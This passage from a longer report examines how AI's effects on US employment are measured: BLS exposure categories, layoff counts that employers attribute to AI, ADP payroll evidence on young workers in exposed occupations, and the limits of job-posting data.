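The records also do not show who is using Claude. Anthropic matches conversations to tasks, and tasks to occupations. If a schoolteacher asks Claude to write a small program for marking tests, the conversation may well add to programmers' measured exposure to AI.

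### The official exposure categories

In August 2026, BLS published exposure categories to accompany its employment projections. It combined five existing measures to create them rather than rating tasks itself.

Three of the five measures that BLS used are based on what AI could do. For one, Felten, Raj and Seamans asked survey respondents whether ten applications of AI were related to the abilities people need at work. The second is the set of scores by Eloundou and co-authors, and the third is by Eisfeldt and co-authors, who had GPT-3.5 Turbo apply much the same test. The other two measures, Anthropic's observed exposure and one from Microsoft, are based on what people already do with AI. Microsoft's measure matches conversations with its Copilot chatbot to work activities and accounts for how often the AI succeeded.

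A score of 0.4 means something different in each of the five measures, so BLS converted the scores to ranks before combining them. Within each measure, it ranked occupations from 0 to 1 by the share of occupations with a lower score. It then took separate medians of the ranks for the three theoretical measures and the two based on use. If clerks ranked 0.9, 0.85 and 0.6 in the first group and 0.7 and 0.4 in the second, their medians would be 0.85 and 0.55. A clustering algorithm then sorted occupations with similar pairs of medians into four categories: low, moderate, high and very high.

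Some measures did not cover every occupation, so BLS estimated the missing ranks from the other measures and the occupation's major group. This affected 75 occupations and 211 of the 4,155 combinations of occupation and measure.

The five inputs are less independent than they look. Eisfeldt and co-authors used the framework of Eloundou and co-authors, and Anthropic counts a task only if Eloundou and co-authors rated it feasible, so three of the five use the same idea from 2023. The median of three numbers always lies between any two of them, so when the two similar measures agree closely about an occupation, the one by Felten, Raj and Seamans has almost no effect on the median.

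BLS warns that the categories do not forecast employment, give the probability that employers will adopt AI, or distinguish between AI that replaces workers and AI that helps them. An occupation in the low category is not necessarily safe. The theoretical measures assume AI no better than that of mid-2023, and the measures of use may reflect early adopters. Most of the five measures also ignore image and video generation, so the category for illustrators could easily be too low. All five treat a job as a set of separate tasks, but a clerk who must still meet every customer in person may not be able to handle more claims even if data entry becomes much faster.

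The categories are also purely relative, so if AI use doubled in every occupation, each would keep its rank and category. Researchers can use the categories to sort workers into more and less exposed groups, but not to measure whether exposure is growing.

### How the choice of score changes the result

An exposure score that picks the wrong occupations usually makes AI's effect on employment look smaller. Suppose AI has cut employment by 4% in a quarter of the workforce and not at all elsewhere. A researcher compares the top quarter on some exposure score with everyone else, but only 60% of the people in that top quarter are affected. Employment in the researcher's exposed group falls by 2.4%. The affected workers whom the score missed make up 13% of the comparison group, and their losses lower its employment by 0.5%. The measured gap is therefore 1.9 percentage points, less than half the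 true gap of 4 points, and a survey that could only just have detected the true gap can't distinguish the measured one from sampling noise.

Errors in exposure scores can also create a false effect. Programmers rank very high in Anthropic's measure because people use Claude so much for coding, and technology companies were cutting staff after the pandemic boom for reasons other than AI. An exposed group with many programmers would therefore lose jobs even if AI had no effect.

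Published results can change with the score used, as they did for California's unemployment claims. Anthropic found that official projections of job growth were slightly weaker for occupations with more observed exposure, but found no such relationship using the feasibility score of Eloundou and co-authors. The choice of score may also be why Kaymak found a larger rise in unemployment in exposed occupations and Massenkoff and McCrory did not.

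But those two studies also differed in other ways. A researcher can find out how much the score matters by running the same comparison on the same workers with several scores. If the result holds for only one score, it may depend on a detail such as the weight given to extra software. If it holds for the feasibility score, the version by Eisfeldt and co-authors, and Anthropic's, that is weaker support than three separate confirmations, because a mistake in the 2023 ratings or in the test behind them could affect all three.

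## Asking employers whether AI cost jobs

Exposure scores are an indirect way to find the jobs that AI has removed. Asking the employers who cut them might seem simpler. The US government once asked employers about jobs lost when work moved abroad, and economists later used a different method to estimate the losses from trade.

### What employers said about work moved abroad

In the early 2000s BLS asked employers what caused their mass layoffs, meaning those that led to at least 50 claims for unemployment benefits. According to the Congressional Research Service, employers said they laid off an average of 11,000 people a year from 2004 to 2011 because work had moved out of the United States. Later studies, which looked at how employment changed as imports grew, linked rising imports from China to the loss of about 76,000 American manufacturing jobs a year over the same period, nearly seven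 times as many.

Part of the gap arises because employers know only their own decisions. If a furniture company closes a factory and has its chairs made in China, its managers would truthfully say the work had moved abroad. If a competitor keeps its factory at home, loses orders to the cheaper chairs and dismisses 200 people, its managers would just as truthfully blame weak sales, and so would a sawmill that supplied both companies. Only the first company's layoffs would be among the 11,000.

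But the two figures also measure different things. The 11,000 are layoffs in any industry that resulted from moving work to any country, and they include only layoffs large enough to qualify. The 76,000 is a fall in manufacturing jobs linked to imports from one country, including jobs lost in small layoffs and jobs that factories stopped filling. The figures would have differed even if every employer had known and reported the true cause of its layoffs, so the gap of 65,000 does not measure employers' mistakes.

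Multiplying a count of AI layoffs by seven would not give the full effect either, because the effects outside a firm that adopts AI include gains as well as losses. In December 2026, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its normal trend (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). A contractor hiring electricians for a data centre might not think of those jobs as created by AI.

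### How many layoffs employers blame on AI

BLS ended its mass layoff programme in 2013, and the best-known counts of layoffs blamed on AI now come from private companies. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, adds up the cuts that US employers announce each month and records the reasons they give. The table combines totals from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, with AI figures from Lichtenberg and from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

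| Period | Announced job cuts | Blamed on AI | Share blamed on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

Goldman Sachs keeps its own count, which includes only layoffs that a company announced and attributed to AI. It reached 208,000 for May 2023 to October 2026. Challenger's total since 2023 is 214,218, or about 193,000 without November 2026, which is within 8% of Goldman's. The two counts probably agree because they draw on many of the same announcements, so neither is much of a check on the other.

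AI's real effect on jobs can't have grown sixteenfold between October and November, but a few large companies can change the monthly count substantially. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, compared with 2,304 a year earlier. One of them, Procter & Gamble, wants to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030 and gave AI as one reason. The company is based in Ohio, where announced cuts rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790, so its plan probably accounts for much of the month's increase.

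Some of the job cuts announced in November may therefore not happen for years, if at all. In early December, Horsley and Martin (2026) reported in *U.S. employers cut more jobs in November than they added* that new claims for unemployment benefits had fallen to their lowest level in decades.

The jump in AI's share from 5% to 21% also exaggerates the change, because announced cuts for other reasons fell sharply. Government cuts dropped by 92%, from roughly 297,000 to 23,794, accounting for more than half of the fall in total cuts. If employers had announced as many cuts as in 2025, the 142,393 blamed on AI would have been 12% of them.

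### Announced cuts, all layoffs and jobs never filled

American employers lay off or dismiss far more people than they announce. BLS counted 1.6 million layoffs and discharges in September 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026). *Job Market* (Carter, 2026) reported 1.567 million for October. The 1,265 cuts blamed on AI in October are equal to fewer than one in 1,200 of that month's layoffs and discharges. The 20,992 blamed on AI in November would be about 1.3% of a typical month's total.

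That is not an estimate of AI's share of all layoffs, because most employers never announce a reason. All the cuts Challenger recorded in October equal less than 3% of that month's layoffs. Applying AI's 21% share to the other 97% would be just as wrong, because Challenger's data come largely from organisations big enough for their plans to make news, while the 1.6 million layoffs include restaurant staff dismissed for poor work and shop assistants whose seasonal jobs have ended.

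The most important omission from Goldman's count, which Lichtenberg notes, is jobs lost through hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clerks, 15% of them leave each year, and it stops replacing them after buying an AI system. After two years it has about 720 clerks and has announced no layoffs, so the 280 lost jobs don't appear in the count. A rival that dismisses 100 clerks and blames AI adds 100. Since much of the adjustment so far seems to have been in hiring, counts of layoffs could stay low even if AI had a substantial effect on employment.

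In June 2026, Goldman also used a model to estimate that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. Goldman's layoff count has averaged about 5,000 a month since May 2023, but the two figures are hard to compare because the model's estimate subtracts jobs gained, while the count covers only announced cuts over a longer period.

### Reasons to blame AI, and reasons not to

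A company explaining a layoff to investors may prefer to say that it is ahead of its competitors with AI rather than admit that its sales are slowing or that it hired too many people. Critics call this "AI-washing". The Congressional Research Service also lists the effects of government policy among the causes that companies may be hiding. Such relabelling could raise the count of AI layoffs without any increase in total layoffs.

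The totals for 2026 are consistent with this. Cuts blamed on AI rose by about 88,000 compared with the first eleven months of 2025, while cuts for other reasons fell by roughly 290,000, even excluding government. But the totals would look the same if AI layoffs had really increased while other pressures on employers eased. Elena Magrini, an economist at Lightcast, said in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that labour data did not show AI replacing workers on a large scale.

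Employers also have reasons to keep quiet about AI. Staff who expect to be replaced may resist a new tool or leave, and a company that admits to replacing workers strengthens the case for taxing or regulating AI. These motives probably matter more when a firm is speaking to its workers or a government than when it is speaking to shareholders.

Even an honest employer may find the question hard to answer. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that compiles the count, argued in April 2026 that some jobs are losing their funding to AI, whether or not AI does the work. If an insurer dismisses ten marketing staff to pay for an AI contract in its claims department, it could fairly say that AI caused the job losses by the counterfactual definition, since the ten would still be employed if the technology did not exist. But the dismissals would not show that AI can do marketing.

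Timing also makes attribution harder. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). A company might learn in 2026 that it needs fewer clerks but wait until a recession in 2028 to dismiss them. It would then probably blame the recession, although without AI it might have kept the clerks or rehired them afterwards.

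### What firms say in surveys

Managers have less reason to impress investors or reassure staff when they fill in a confidential survey. Their answers so far suggest that AI has had little effect on headcount. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, a collaboration involving several central banks, nine in ten executives reported no effect on their own firm's employment over three years. When the Census Bureau first added detailed AI questions to BTOS, in the winter of 2023–24, few of the firms using AI said it had reduced their headcount, although many said it had taken over tasks.

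Employers' answers are better evidence about dismissals than about hiring. A manager remembers dismissing 20 people, but to report that the firm hired ten people instead of 12 because of AI, she has to estimate how many it would have hired without AI. In a growing firm, she may never have thought about this. The Census Bureau's proposed BTOS question about AI's effect on new employees would at least direct her attention to hiring.

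Agencies could ask workers instead. *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, proposes a yearly supplement to the household survey that would ask whether generative AI had changed the size of a person's immediate team in the previous six months. Workers may notice an unfilled post that managers at head office have forgotten. But the survey would put this question only to employed people who use generative AI at work, so it would miss anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another.

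### Making employers answer

Layoff notices are the most direct attempt to require employers to answer. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to give advance warning of mass layoffs and plant closures. Beech points out that the notices go to state and local governments, not the federal government, and leave out remote workers, contractors and people at smaller employers.

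In March 2025, New York State began asking employers on its layoff notice form whether technological innovation or automation was a reason for the layoffs. Hundreds of employers filed notices in the first few months, and none ticked the box. Across the country, employers publicly blamed AI for 54,836 job cuts in 2025, by Challenger's count.

Companies may exaggerate AI's role in public and be more careful on a government form. Or they may understate it on the form because they fear attracting regulators or angering staff. New York's form also covers only layoffs large enough to require a notice there, so the two sources do not describe the same layoffs. We therefore can't learn much from this result about how many jobs have been lost to AI, but it suggests that employers' answers depend heavily on who is asking.

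In November 2025 the senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. The bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had decided not to fill. Including these unfilled positions is its main advantage over existing counts, since announcements and layoff notices don't cover them. A common definition would also let researchers compare companies, which they can't do with press releases.

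The bill would not solve the problem seen in the trade figures, because each company would still report only its own decisions. Companies would also have to judge which cuts were due to AI, and would have the same reasons as in New York to answer no. In June 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation compared mandatory disclosure, then only a proposal, with adding occupations to the wage records that employers already file, and judged the second option less burdensome. That option would also not require employers to give a cause for job cuts.

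Congress has so far put more pressure on statistical agencies than on employers. HR Brew's *Economists call for more DOL data on AI’s impact* reported that 40 economists, including Brynjolfsson, urged the Department of Labor in September 2025 to make data on AI and jobs a priority. Congress then attached a directive to the 2026 federal budget calling on BLS to track AI's effects on the economy, "including job loss, creation, and displacement". In spring 2026 Warner and Hawley led nine senators in a letter urging BLS, the Census Bureau and the Department of Labor to improve three surveys.

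- For the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which follows the same people for decades, the timing matters most. A new group of young people enters in 2027, and the agency was already testing its questions in 2026. AI questions in the first round would record who used the technology at the start of their careers, but it would take years to see how those careers turned out.
- For the household survey, the Foundation for American Innovation suggests three monthly questions on whether people use generative AI at work, how often, and whether their employer provides it. Researchers could then compare AI use and employment for the same person, though the sample would still be too small for most single occupations.
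- The senators also back the idea of adding occupations to JOLTS, and want it to record pay as well. The foundation objects that longer questionnaires could reduce the number of replies, which is only 7,000 to 8,000 a month.

The foundation would rather add occupations to wage records, but the states collect those records and the federal government has little direct control over what they ask. Congress could require the change, pay for it or offer a model law. By June 2026 the idea had got no further than a draft from the House Committee on Appropriations for the 2027 budget, which recommends that the Department of Labor write common data standards for the states.

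BLS has since published its exposure categories. The Census Bureau has proposed its extra BTOS questions, which would again rely on firms' own reports.

Employers' statements may be most useful as a list of companies and dates. Hyman and his co-authors used six such employers to test unemployment claims. If states pooled their layoff notices in one national file, researchers could run that test on hundreds of employers and follow the occupations of the people laid off whether or not the company had blamed AI.

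## Private payroll data: fast and detailed, but not the whole workforce

A company that runs other firms' payrolls learns of a hire or departure the next time it pays a client's employees, without having to ask the employer. It also knows what each employee earns and usually has their job title and year of birth. If an insurer stops recruiting young claims clerks, the number of young clerks on its payroll starts to fall within months, regardless of what the insurer tells investors.

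ADP, the largest American payroll company, processes pay for more than 26 million workers, roughly a fifth of the private-sector workforce by Pew Research Center's estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in the household survey in a month, and the survey's estimates for a single occupation and age group commonly change by 20% or more between months. Their study of ADP's records has far less of this noise and is the main evidence that young workers in exposed occupations are falling behind.

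### How the study counts jobs

From the 26 million records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen kept only full-time employees under 70 at firms that had run their payroll through ADP in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. That left between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. They held the set of firms fixed because ADP gains and loses clients. If a retailer with 10,000 staff moved its payroll to ADP, the records would gain 10,000 jobs that already existed. The researchers also built a smaller panel that starts in January 2018, to see how employment changed before ChatGPT.

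The next step is to assign each worker an occupation. ADP sorts jobs into more than 7,000 standard titles, and its research staff use job descriptions and the employer's industry to match each title to a code on the 2010 occupation list. The study's researchers converted these codes to attach exposure scores. For their main results, they used the scores that Eloundou and co-authors produced with GPT-4, giving half weight to tasks that need extra software, and split the occupations into fifths by exposure.

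Each fifth contains the same number of occupations but not the same number of workers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which updates the study's results every month, launched with a similar panel of 25,000 firms. In November 2022, the most exposed fifth of occupations employed 38.3% of that panel's 4.6 million workers, and the least exposed fifth employed 6.4%.

### What happened to young workers

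Total employment at the firms in the study rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%, so the researchers see no widespread displacement. Employment grew in every age group over 25, by as much as 11% for people aged 35 to 40, but fell by 2% for 22- to 25-year-olds.

That small fall combines an 11% drop in employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations with a 10% rise in the other three, the same two changes behind the study's 19% shortfall. The two exposed fifths employed about 57% of people this age, so the drop cut the age group's employment by about 6%, and growth in the other occupations offset roughly two-thirds of that. People aged 22 to 25 hold only about 7% of the jobs in the panel, so the same drop amounts to less than half a percent of the panel's total employment, which someone looking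 only at the total would miss.

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths *grew* by about 10%.

The panel is large enough to follow single occupations by age. ADP Research's *Yes, AI is affecting employment. Here’s the data* (2025), an article on the study's first version, reported that by July 2025 employment of the youngest software developers was 20% below its late-2022 peak. For the youngest customer service workers it was nearly 11% below, while employment of health aides had risen in every age group. (The article's title goes further than the study, which does not claim that AI caused the declines.)

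To find out whether young people were losing jobs or not getting them, the researchers counted a hire whenever someone appeared on a firm's payroll who had not been there a month earlier, and a separation whenever someone disappeared from it. Hiring and separation rates have both fallen at all ages since 2022. Among young workers, hiring fell more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. The drop in separations was no smaller in the highly exposed jobs, whereas a wave of dismissals would have raised separations there.

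They also used Anthropic's records of Claude conversations, which distinguish people who hand a task over to the AI from people who work through it with the AI. Employment of young workers declined in occupations where handing over is common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the measure of handing over was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower among 22- to 25-year-olds, and the association weakened steadily with age. The researchers found no such decline in occupations where people mostly work with the AI.

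Trends in pay differed little between more and less exposed occupations. But ADP's figure covers only base pay, so it would show no change if a bank cut its junior analysts' bonuses.

The researchers repeated the comparison with five other exposure scores, including Microsoft's measure of Copilot use, and each time employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 10% to 13%. This supports the finding better than agreement among several versions of the 2023 ratings would, though all the comparisons use the same firms.

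### Why the headline went from 13% to 19%

The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a relative fall of 13%. The November 2025 version reported 16%, and the current one reports 19%. The researchers changed the measure along the way, so these figures don't by themselves show that the gap grew by half in less than a year.

The 13% and 16% came from regressions that adjusted for firm-wide changes in employment. If a bank cut every kind of job by 10%, the cut would not affect the estimate. If it cut exposed jobs by 15% and the rest by 10%, only the difference would count as an effect of exposure. The 19% has no such adjustment. It compares all the exposed jobs in the panel with all the others, so it also includes the effect of exposed workers being at firms that did badly. By this simpler measure the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four points, not six.

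The researchers say they prefer the simpler measure because it requires no modelling choices. The regressions had also become less stable. After improving how they matched occupation codes and filled in missing ones, the researchers reran the original regression on data to June 2026. The estimated fall in the most exposed fifth was 5.3 log points (at this size, nearly the same as percent), down from 11.7 in the first version, and was no longer statistically significant. In the second most exposed fifth, the estimated fall grew slightly, from 10.5 to 12.8. A regression with looser rules about which firms to include gave falls of 6.8 and 11.3 for the two groups, both statistically significant.

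The direction of the estimate has held up better than its size. Comparisons within firms now give a figure below 19%, and the result for the most exposed fifth, where an effect of AI should be strongest, depends on which firms the researchers include.

### Who the panel leaves out

Very few firms in the panel have fewer than ten employees. The panel overrepresents manufacturing and wholesale firms and underrepresents shops, hotels and restaurants. Exposed occupations are also more common in it than in either of the two big household surveys, for both women and men.

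Restricting the panel to firms with records in every month also leaves out firms that closed during the period. The table, from the study's appendix, shows how much this rule affects the results for total employment.

| Measure of employment | Change, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| ADP, fixed panel of firms | +6.3% |
| ADP, firms free to enter and leave | −3.7% |
| BLS payroll survey, private employers | +2.8% |

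The two ADP figures are ten points apart, and the official figure lies between them. Firms that survive tend to grow, which probably explains the first figure. Much of the second presumably comes from clients joining or leaving ADP, which is unrelated to how many people they employ.

ADP Research says its clients are more resilient and faster-growing than employers in general. It corrects for this in the National Employment Report, its monthly estimate of private jobs, by matching growth to the tax records in QCEW, and since January 2026 it has done so with every quarterly QCEW release. The panel used in the study of young workers has no such correction.

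Excess growth matters only if it differs between exposed and unexposed occupations. If both grew 3% too fast, the ratio between them, and so the 19%, would not change. But suppose the panel's firms employed 1,000 young programmers and now employ 900, and 60 of the missing 100 work at start-ups outside the panel, founded since 2021. The panel would show a 10% fall when the true fall was 4%. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors are particularly concerned about this kind of movement. They got similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but ADP has so few very small clients that this is a weak test for start-ups.

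The panel could also understate the jobs lost to AI. If AI helped to put a translation agency out of business in 2024, the panel would leave out the agency and all the jobs it lost.

About 30% of job titles are missing. Where they can, the researchers fill each gap with the worker's most recent earlier occupation or, if there is none, the next one recorded. With both kinds of filling, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth was 12% below its November 2022 level in June 2026. It was 7% below when they carried forward only earlier occupations, and 8% below with no filling.

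Part of that difference may come from how the method fills in missing job titles. It can fill a blank in 2022 from any later month, but there is no later month for a blank in June 2026, when the data end. The method therefore adds more people at the start than at the end, and this imbalance is probably largest among the young, who have the shortest records. The same would happen in less exposed occupations, so the method distorts the gap only if blanks are more common in one group. The researchers found that the share of blanks differs more between sectors than between ages. The least exposed fifths grew under all three methods, so filling in titles did not create the pattern, but it may have enlarged it.

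### A check against a national survey

The American Community Survey (ACS), the Census Bureau's large yearly household survey, records age and occupation and, unlike ADP's panel, is meant to represent everyone. The researchers used both sources to compare employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 2022 to 2024, the latest years the ACS then covered. In the ADP data, growth was 13.2 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth. In the ACS, it was 2.2 points lower, with a 95% interval from 5.5 points lower to 1.1 points higher. The ACS result is therefore consistent with no gap, but not with one as large as ADP's.

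The table breaks the comparison down by sector, with the ACS limited to full-time civilian employees to match ADP.

| Sector | Share of young workers, ADP | Share of young workers, ACS | Gap in ADP (points) | Gap in ACS (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | 34% | 22% | −23.1 | −21.3 (−35.3 to −7.2) |
| Goods-producing | 23% | 20% | −3.7 | +5.7 (−2.3 to +13.6) |
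| Trade, transport and utilities | 18% | 21% | −10.9 | −4.9 (−14.2 to +4.3) |
| Education, health and public administration | 16% | 24% | −7.4 | +24.5 (+10.4 to +38.6) |
| Leisure and other services | 10% | 14% | −8.0 | −1.5 (−14.1 to +11.1) |

In professional, information and financial services, the two sources agree closely, though the ACS interval is wide enough to include a gap of either 10 or 30 points. In education, health and public administration, their estimates have opposite signs, and this sector accounts for most of the overall disagreement.

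The difference between the ADP and ACS gaps doesn't seem to come from counting different kinds of worker. Leaving part-timers, the self-employed and the armed forces out of the ACS moved its overall gap only from −2.2 to −1.9. The mix of sectors isn't enough to explain the difference either. Averaging ADP's sector gaps using the ACS's shares of young workers, a crude form of reweighting, shrinks ADP's overall gap by less than two points.

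In education, health and public administration, ADP and the ACS differ mainly on the least exposed jobs, such as cleaner and care aide. Employment of young people in those jobs grew by 14.6% in ADP's data and fell by 11.9% in the ACS. The figures for the most exposed jobs were much closer, with growth of 7.3% in ADP's data and 12.6% in the ACS. ADP's clients may be unusual employers in this sector. Public administration, for instance, makes up only 1.5% of employment in the ADP panel.

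Another possible explanation is that the Census Bureau substantially changed the ACS's weights for 2024 after revising its estimates of immigration, much as new population controls shift the monthly household survey. The change mainly affected people who are not householders, roughly those living in a home that someone else owns or rents. Among young workers, 73% of the least exposed fifth are non-householders, compared with 62% of the most exposed fifth, and the average weight of the least exposed group fell by more. The data may therefore show fewer cleaners and care aides partly because each respondent counted for less.

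The researchers also tried counting respondents without weights. The ACS gap for full-time employees went from −1.9 to −4.2, which closes about a fifth of the distance to ADP. In education, health and public administration, the ACS gap halved, from +24.5 to +11.2, but stayed positive. A raw count is flawed too, since it also changes when some groups become less willing to reply.

Most likely, the decline among young white-collar workers is real and ADP's panel exaggerates how far it extends to the rest of the economy. According to the study, its percentages should not be applied to the whole country. The comparison also stops in 2024, and ADP's gap had grown from 13.2 to about 20.5 points by mid-2026.

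### Who can see the records

ADP supplied the records under an agreement that forbids the researchers from sharing them. Other economists can download monthly results by occupation and request the code, but they cannot test a different rule for choosing firms or filling in job titles. ADP may review the paper to prevent the disclosure of confidential information. It also supports the Stanford lab as a corporate member and funds an unrelated research project there. Nothing suggests that this affected the findings, but outsiders cannot check by repeating the work.

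ADP also hides its clients' identities, even from the researchers, so they can't look up which firms use AI and have to use state averages instead. In the states where people use Claude most, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by about 19%, more than in the states where people use it least. This is consistent with AI reducing their employment, but those states may well differ from the others in many other ways, including how many technology firms they have.

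A private company can also stop sharing its data. The US Federal Reserve had received weekly ADP figures since at least 2018, covering about 20% of private-sector workers with a one-week delay, according to a letter to ADP from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, cited the figures in a speech on August 28, 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Fed's Loss of ADP Labor Statistics Adds to Data Vacuum* (2025) reported that ADP stopped providing them after that speech. Fortune (2025) also dates the end to late August, and Pew Research Center describes the arrangement as over.

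It is not publicly known why ADP stopped sharing its data with the Fed. ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson, declined to explain when reporters asked her in late October, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *ADP Rolls Out Weekly U.S. Payrolls After Halting Data to Fed*. By then the government shutdown had also stopped the official jobs report, so the Fed was about to set interest rates without either source.

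On the day Richardson spoke to reporters, ADP began publishing a weekly public estimate. The first showed job growth averaging 14,250 a week over the four weeks to October 11 (ADP, 2025). The estimate is a single national total, with no breakdown by occupation or age. The Fed's version had been more detailed than even ADP's monthly public figures (Axios, *The real trouble with the Fed's jobs data turmoil*, 2025).

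Official figures can stop too, as they did during the shutdown, but BLS is legally required to publish employment figures every month. ADP has no legal duty to supply data to the Fed or Stanford. If it ended the Stanford arrangement, the series on young workers would stop, because nobody else holds the same records.

A smaller problem is that, from the end of 2027, the monthly series will have no data from before ChatGPT's release for comparison unless its method changes. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses firms with five years of history and moves the five-year window forward each month. The lab plans to expand and reweight the sample.

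Other payroll companies cover different parts of the economy. The Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data* lists Gusto's small-business figures among the main substitutes used during the shutdown. Gusto's records would complement ADP's panel, whose biggest gap is small firms. Paychex also publishes job figures. But GlobeSt's *private job reports take the lead as federal data stalls* (2026) points out that the private sources cover only their own clients or users, who are not a random sample, and that none is as broad as the federal survey, which covers more than 600,000 work sites.

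Combining records from several payroll companies would not be simple either. A growing firm that moved its payroll from Gusto to ADP would look like a closure in one dataset and a new employer in the other, unless both companies agreed to reveal who their clients were.

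## Job postings and online profiles

A job enters payroll records only when someone is first paid for it. Employers usually advertise the job some weeks earlier, and the advertisement describes the work, which payroll records do not. Several companies collect these advertisements in bulk, and some also collect the profiles that workers post on sites such as LinkedIn. Both sources are quicker and more detailed than most official figures, but employers and workers write them to fill or find jobs, not to measure employment.

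### From web pages to a dataset

Economists most often use data from Lightcast, formerly Burning Glass Technologies. It has gathered more than 435 million American job advertisements since 2010 from over 220,000 websites, including company career pages and job boards, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026). Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* explains that programs called spiders visit each site regularly and copy any new advertisement.

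Lightcast then removes duplicates, which can make up 80% of what it collects. It counts one posting when the same employer advertises the same job title in the same place on two sites within 60 days. This rule can count too few jobs or too many. If an insurer wants two claims clerks in Columbus and advertises the jobs on different sites a month apart, Lightcast will probably count one posting. If an employer posts the same advertisement on different sites every day for a year, Lightcast would count six.

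Next, software turns the text into data. Lightcast applies written rules to clear cases, uses a machine-learning model to assign occupations to the rest, and extracts an average of 13 skills from each posting. The software must use context to tell whether "AWS" means Amazon Web Services or the American Welding Society. It also fills gaps with assumptions, so an advertisement that doesn't mention hours counts as full-time.

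Every month Lightcast runs its latest software over all its job advertisements, old and new. When it added "Generative AI Agents" to its list of skills in January 2025, it could therefore look for that skill in earlier years too, whereas a new official occupation code has no such history. The drawback is that a researcher who downloads the data in March and again in September may get different figures for the same year.

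The job site Indeed combines advertisements that employers post on it with others it finds around the web. Indeed Hiring Lab's *job postings tracker* is a free daily index, with the level on February 1, 2020 set to 100. It is a seasonally adjusted seven-day average and sorts jobs into Indeed's own groups instead of official occupations. Berger noted that postings stopped falling year on year in late September 2026, after almost four years of declines.

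The main public alternative is the National Labor Exchange, a non-profit partnership between an employers' association and the state workforce agencies. More than 300,000 employers supply its advertisements, partly because federal contractors must file their openings with state employment offices. Approved researchers can use the full text for free (WAPES, *Real-time job posting data now available through NLx Research Hub at NASWA*, 2022). Meisenbacher and colleagues used 155 million of these advertisements to build open-source tools that match the text to O\*NET's tasks, so anyone can inspect how the matching works. Commercial companies generally keep their methods secret.

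They also describe the only independent comparison of the exchange with a large commercial dataset, which a University of Virginia team made in 2019. In the region and period studied, Burning Glass had 24% more advertisements than the exchange, but 29% of them were duplicates, against 6% in the exchange. Burning Glass therefore had about 6% fewer distinct advertisements. Its fields for occupation, education and experience were less than 80% accurate. Burning Glass, now Lightcast, has since changed its methods, so its error rates may well be lower.

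### Why postings are not vacancies

Some jobs never appear online because the employer promotes someone or hires a friend of an employee. This matters most for measuring AI's effect if the share of such jobs changes. Suppose an insurer hires 100 clerks a year and advertises 70 of the posts. If it starts receiving so many AI-written applications that it relies more on referrals and advertises only 50, its postings fall by 29% while its hiring stays the same.

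One advertisement can also represent many hires. Indeed Hiring Lab points out that employment in a field can therefore grow while postings do not. If a warehouse recruits 40 packers with one advertisement and 20 with another the next year, its hiring halves but its number of postings stays the same.

Other advertisements lead to no hire. In a 2024 analysis, the recruitment software company Greenhouse classified 18% to 22% of the jobs advertised through its system in any quarter as never filled. Some of those employers may have advertised only to look as if they were growing or to collect CVs for later. Others presumably had a real vacancy but lost the budget for it. The advertisement disappears from the web either way, so the two cases look the same in scraped data. Greenhouse's customers are not a random sample of employers, so the national share could be quite different.

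The set of websites being scraped changes too. Lightcast's *Lighcast Postings (US)* told customers that American postings would rise in June and July 2025 because the company had added some specialist job boards, gone back to a site it used to scrape, and improved its scraping of others. Lightcast can recode old advertisements, but it can't recover those that came and went on a site it wasn't scraping, so part of the rise between May and July would come from the changes in scraping. Changes in method can also alter past figures. Lightcast's *HWOL changelog* says that a new way of removing duplicates, introduced in November 2023, would change historical counts in Help Wanted OnLine, an index it produces with the Conference Board, by 1% to 3% on average.

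Online advertisements also over-represent large firms and highly educated workers. An OECD paper, *How well do online job postings match national sources*, compared Lightcast's data with official vacancy figures in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and found a considerably closer match by region than by occupation or industry. This is a problem for research on AI, which compares occupations far more often than regions.

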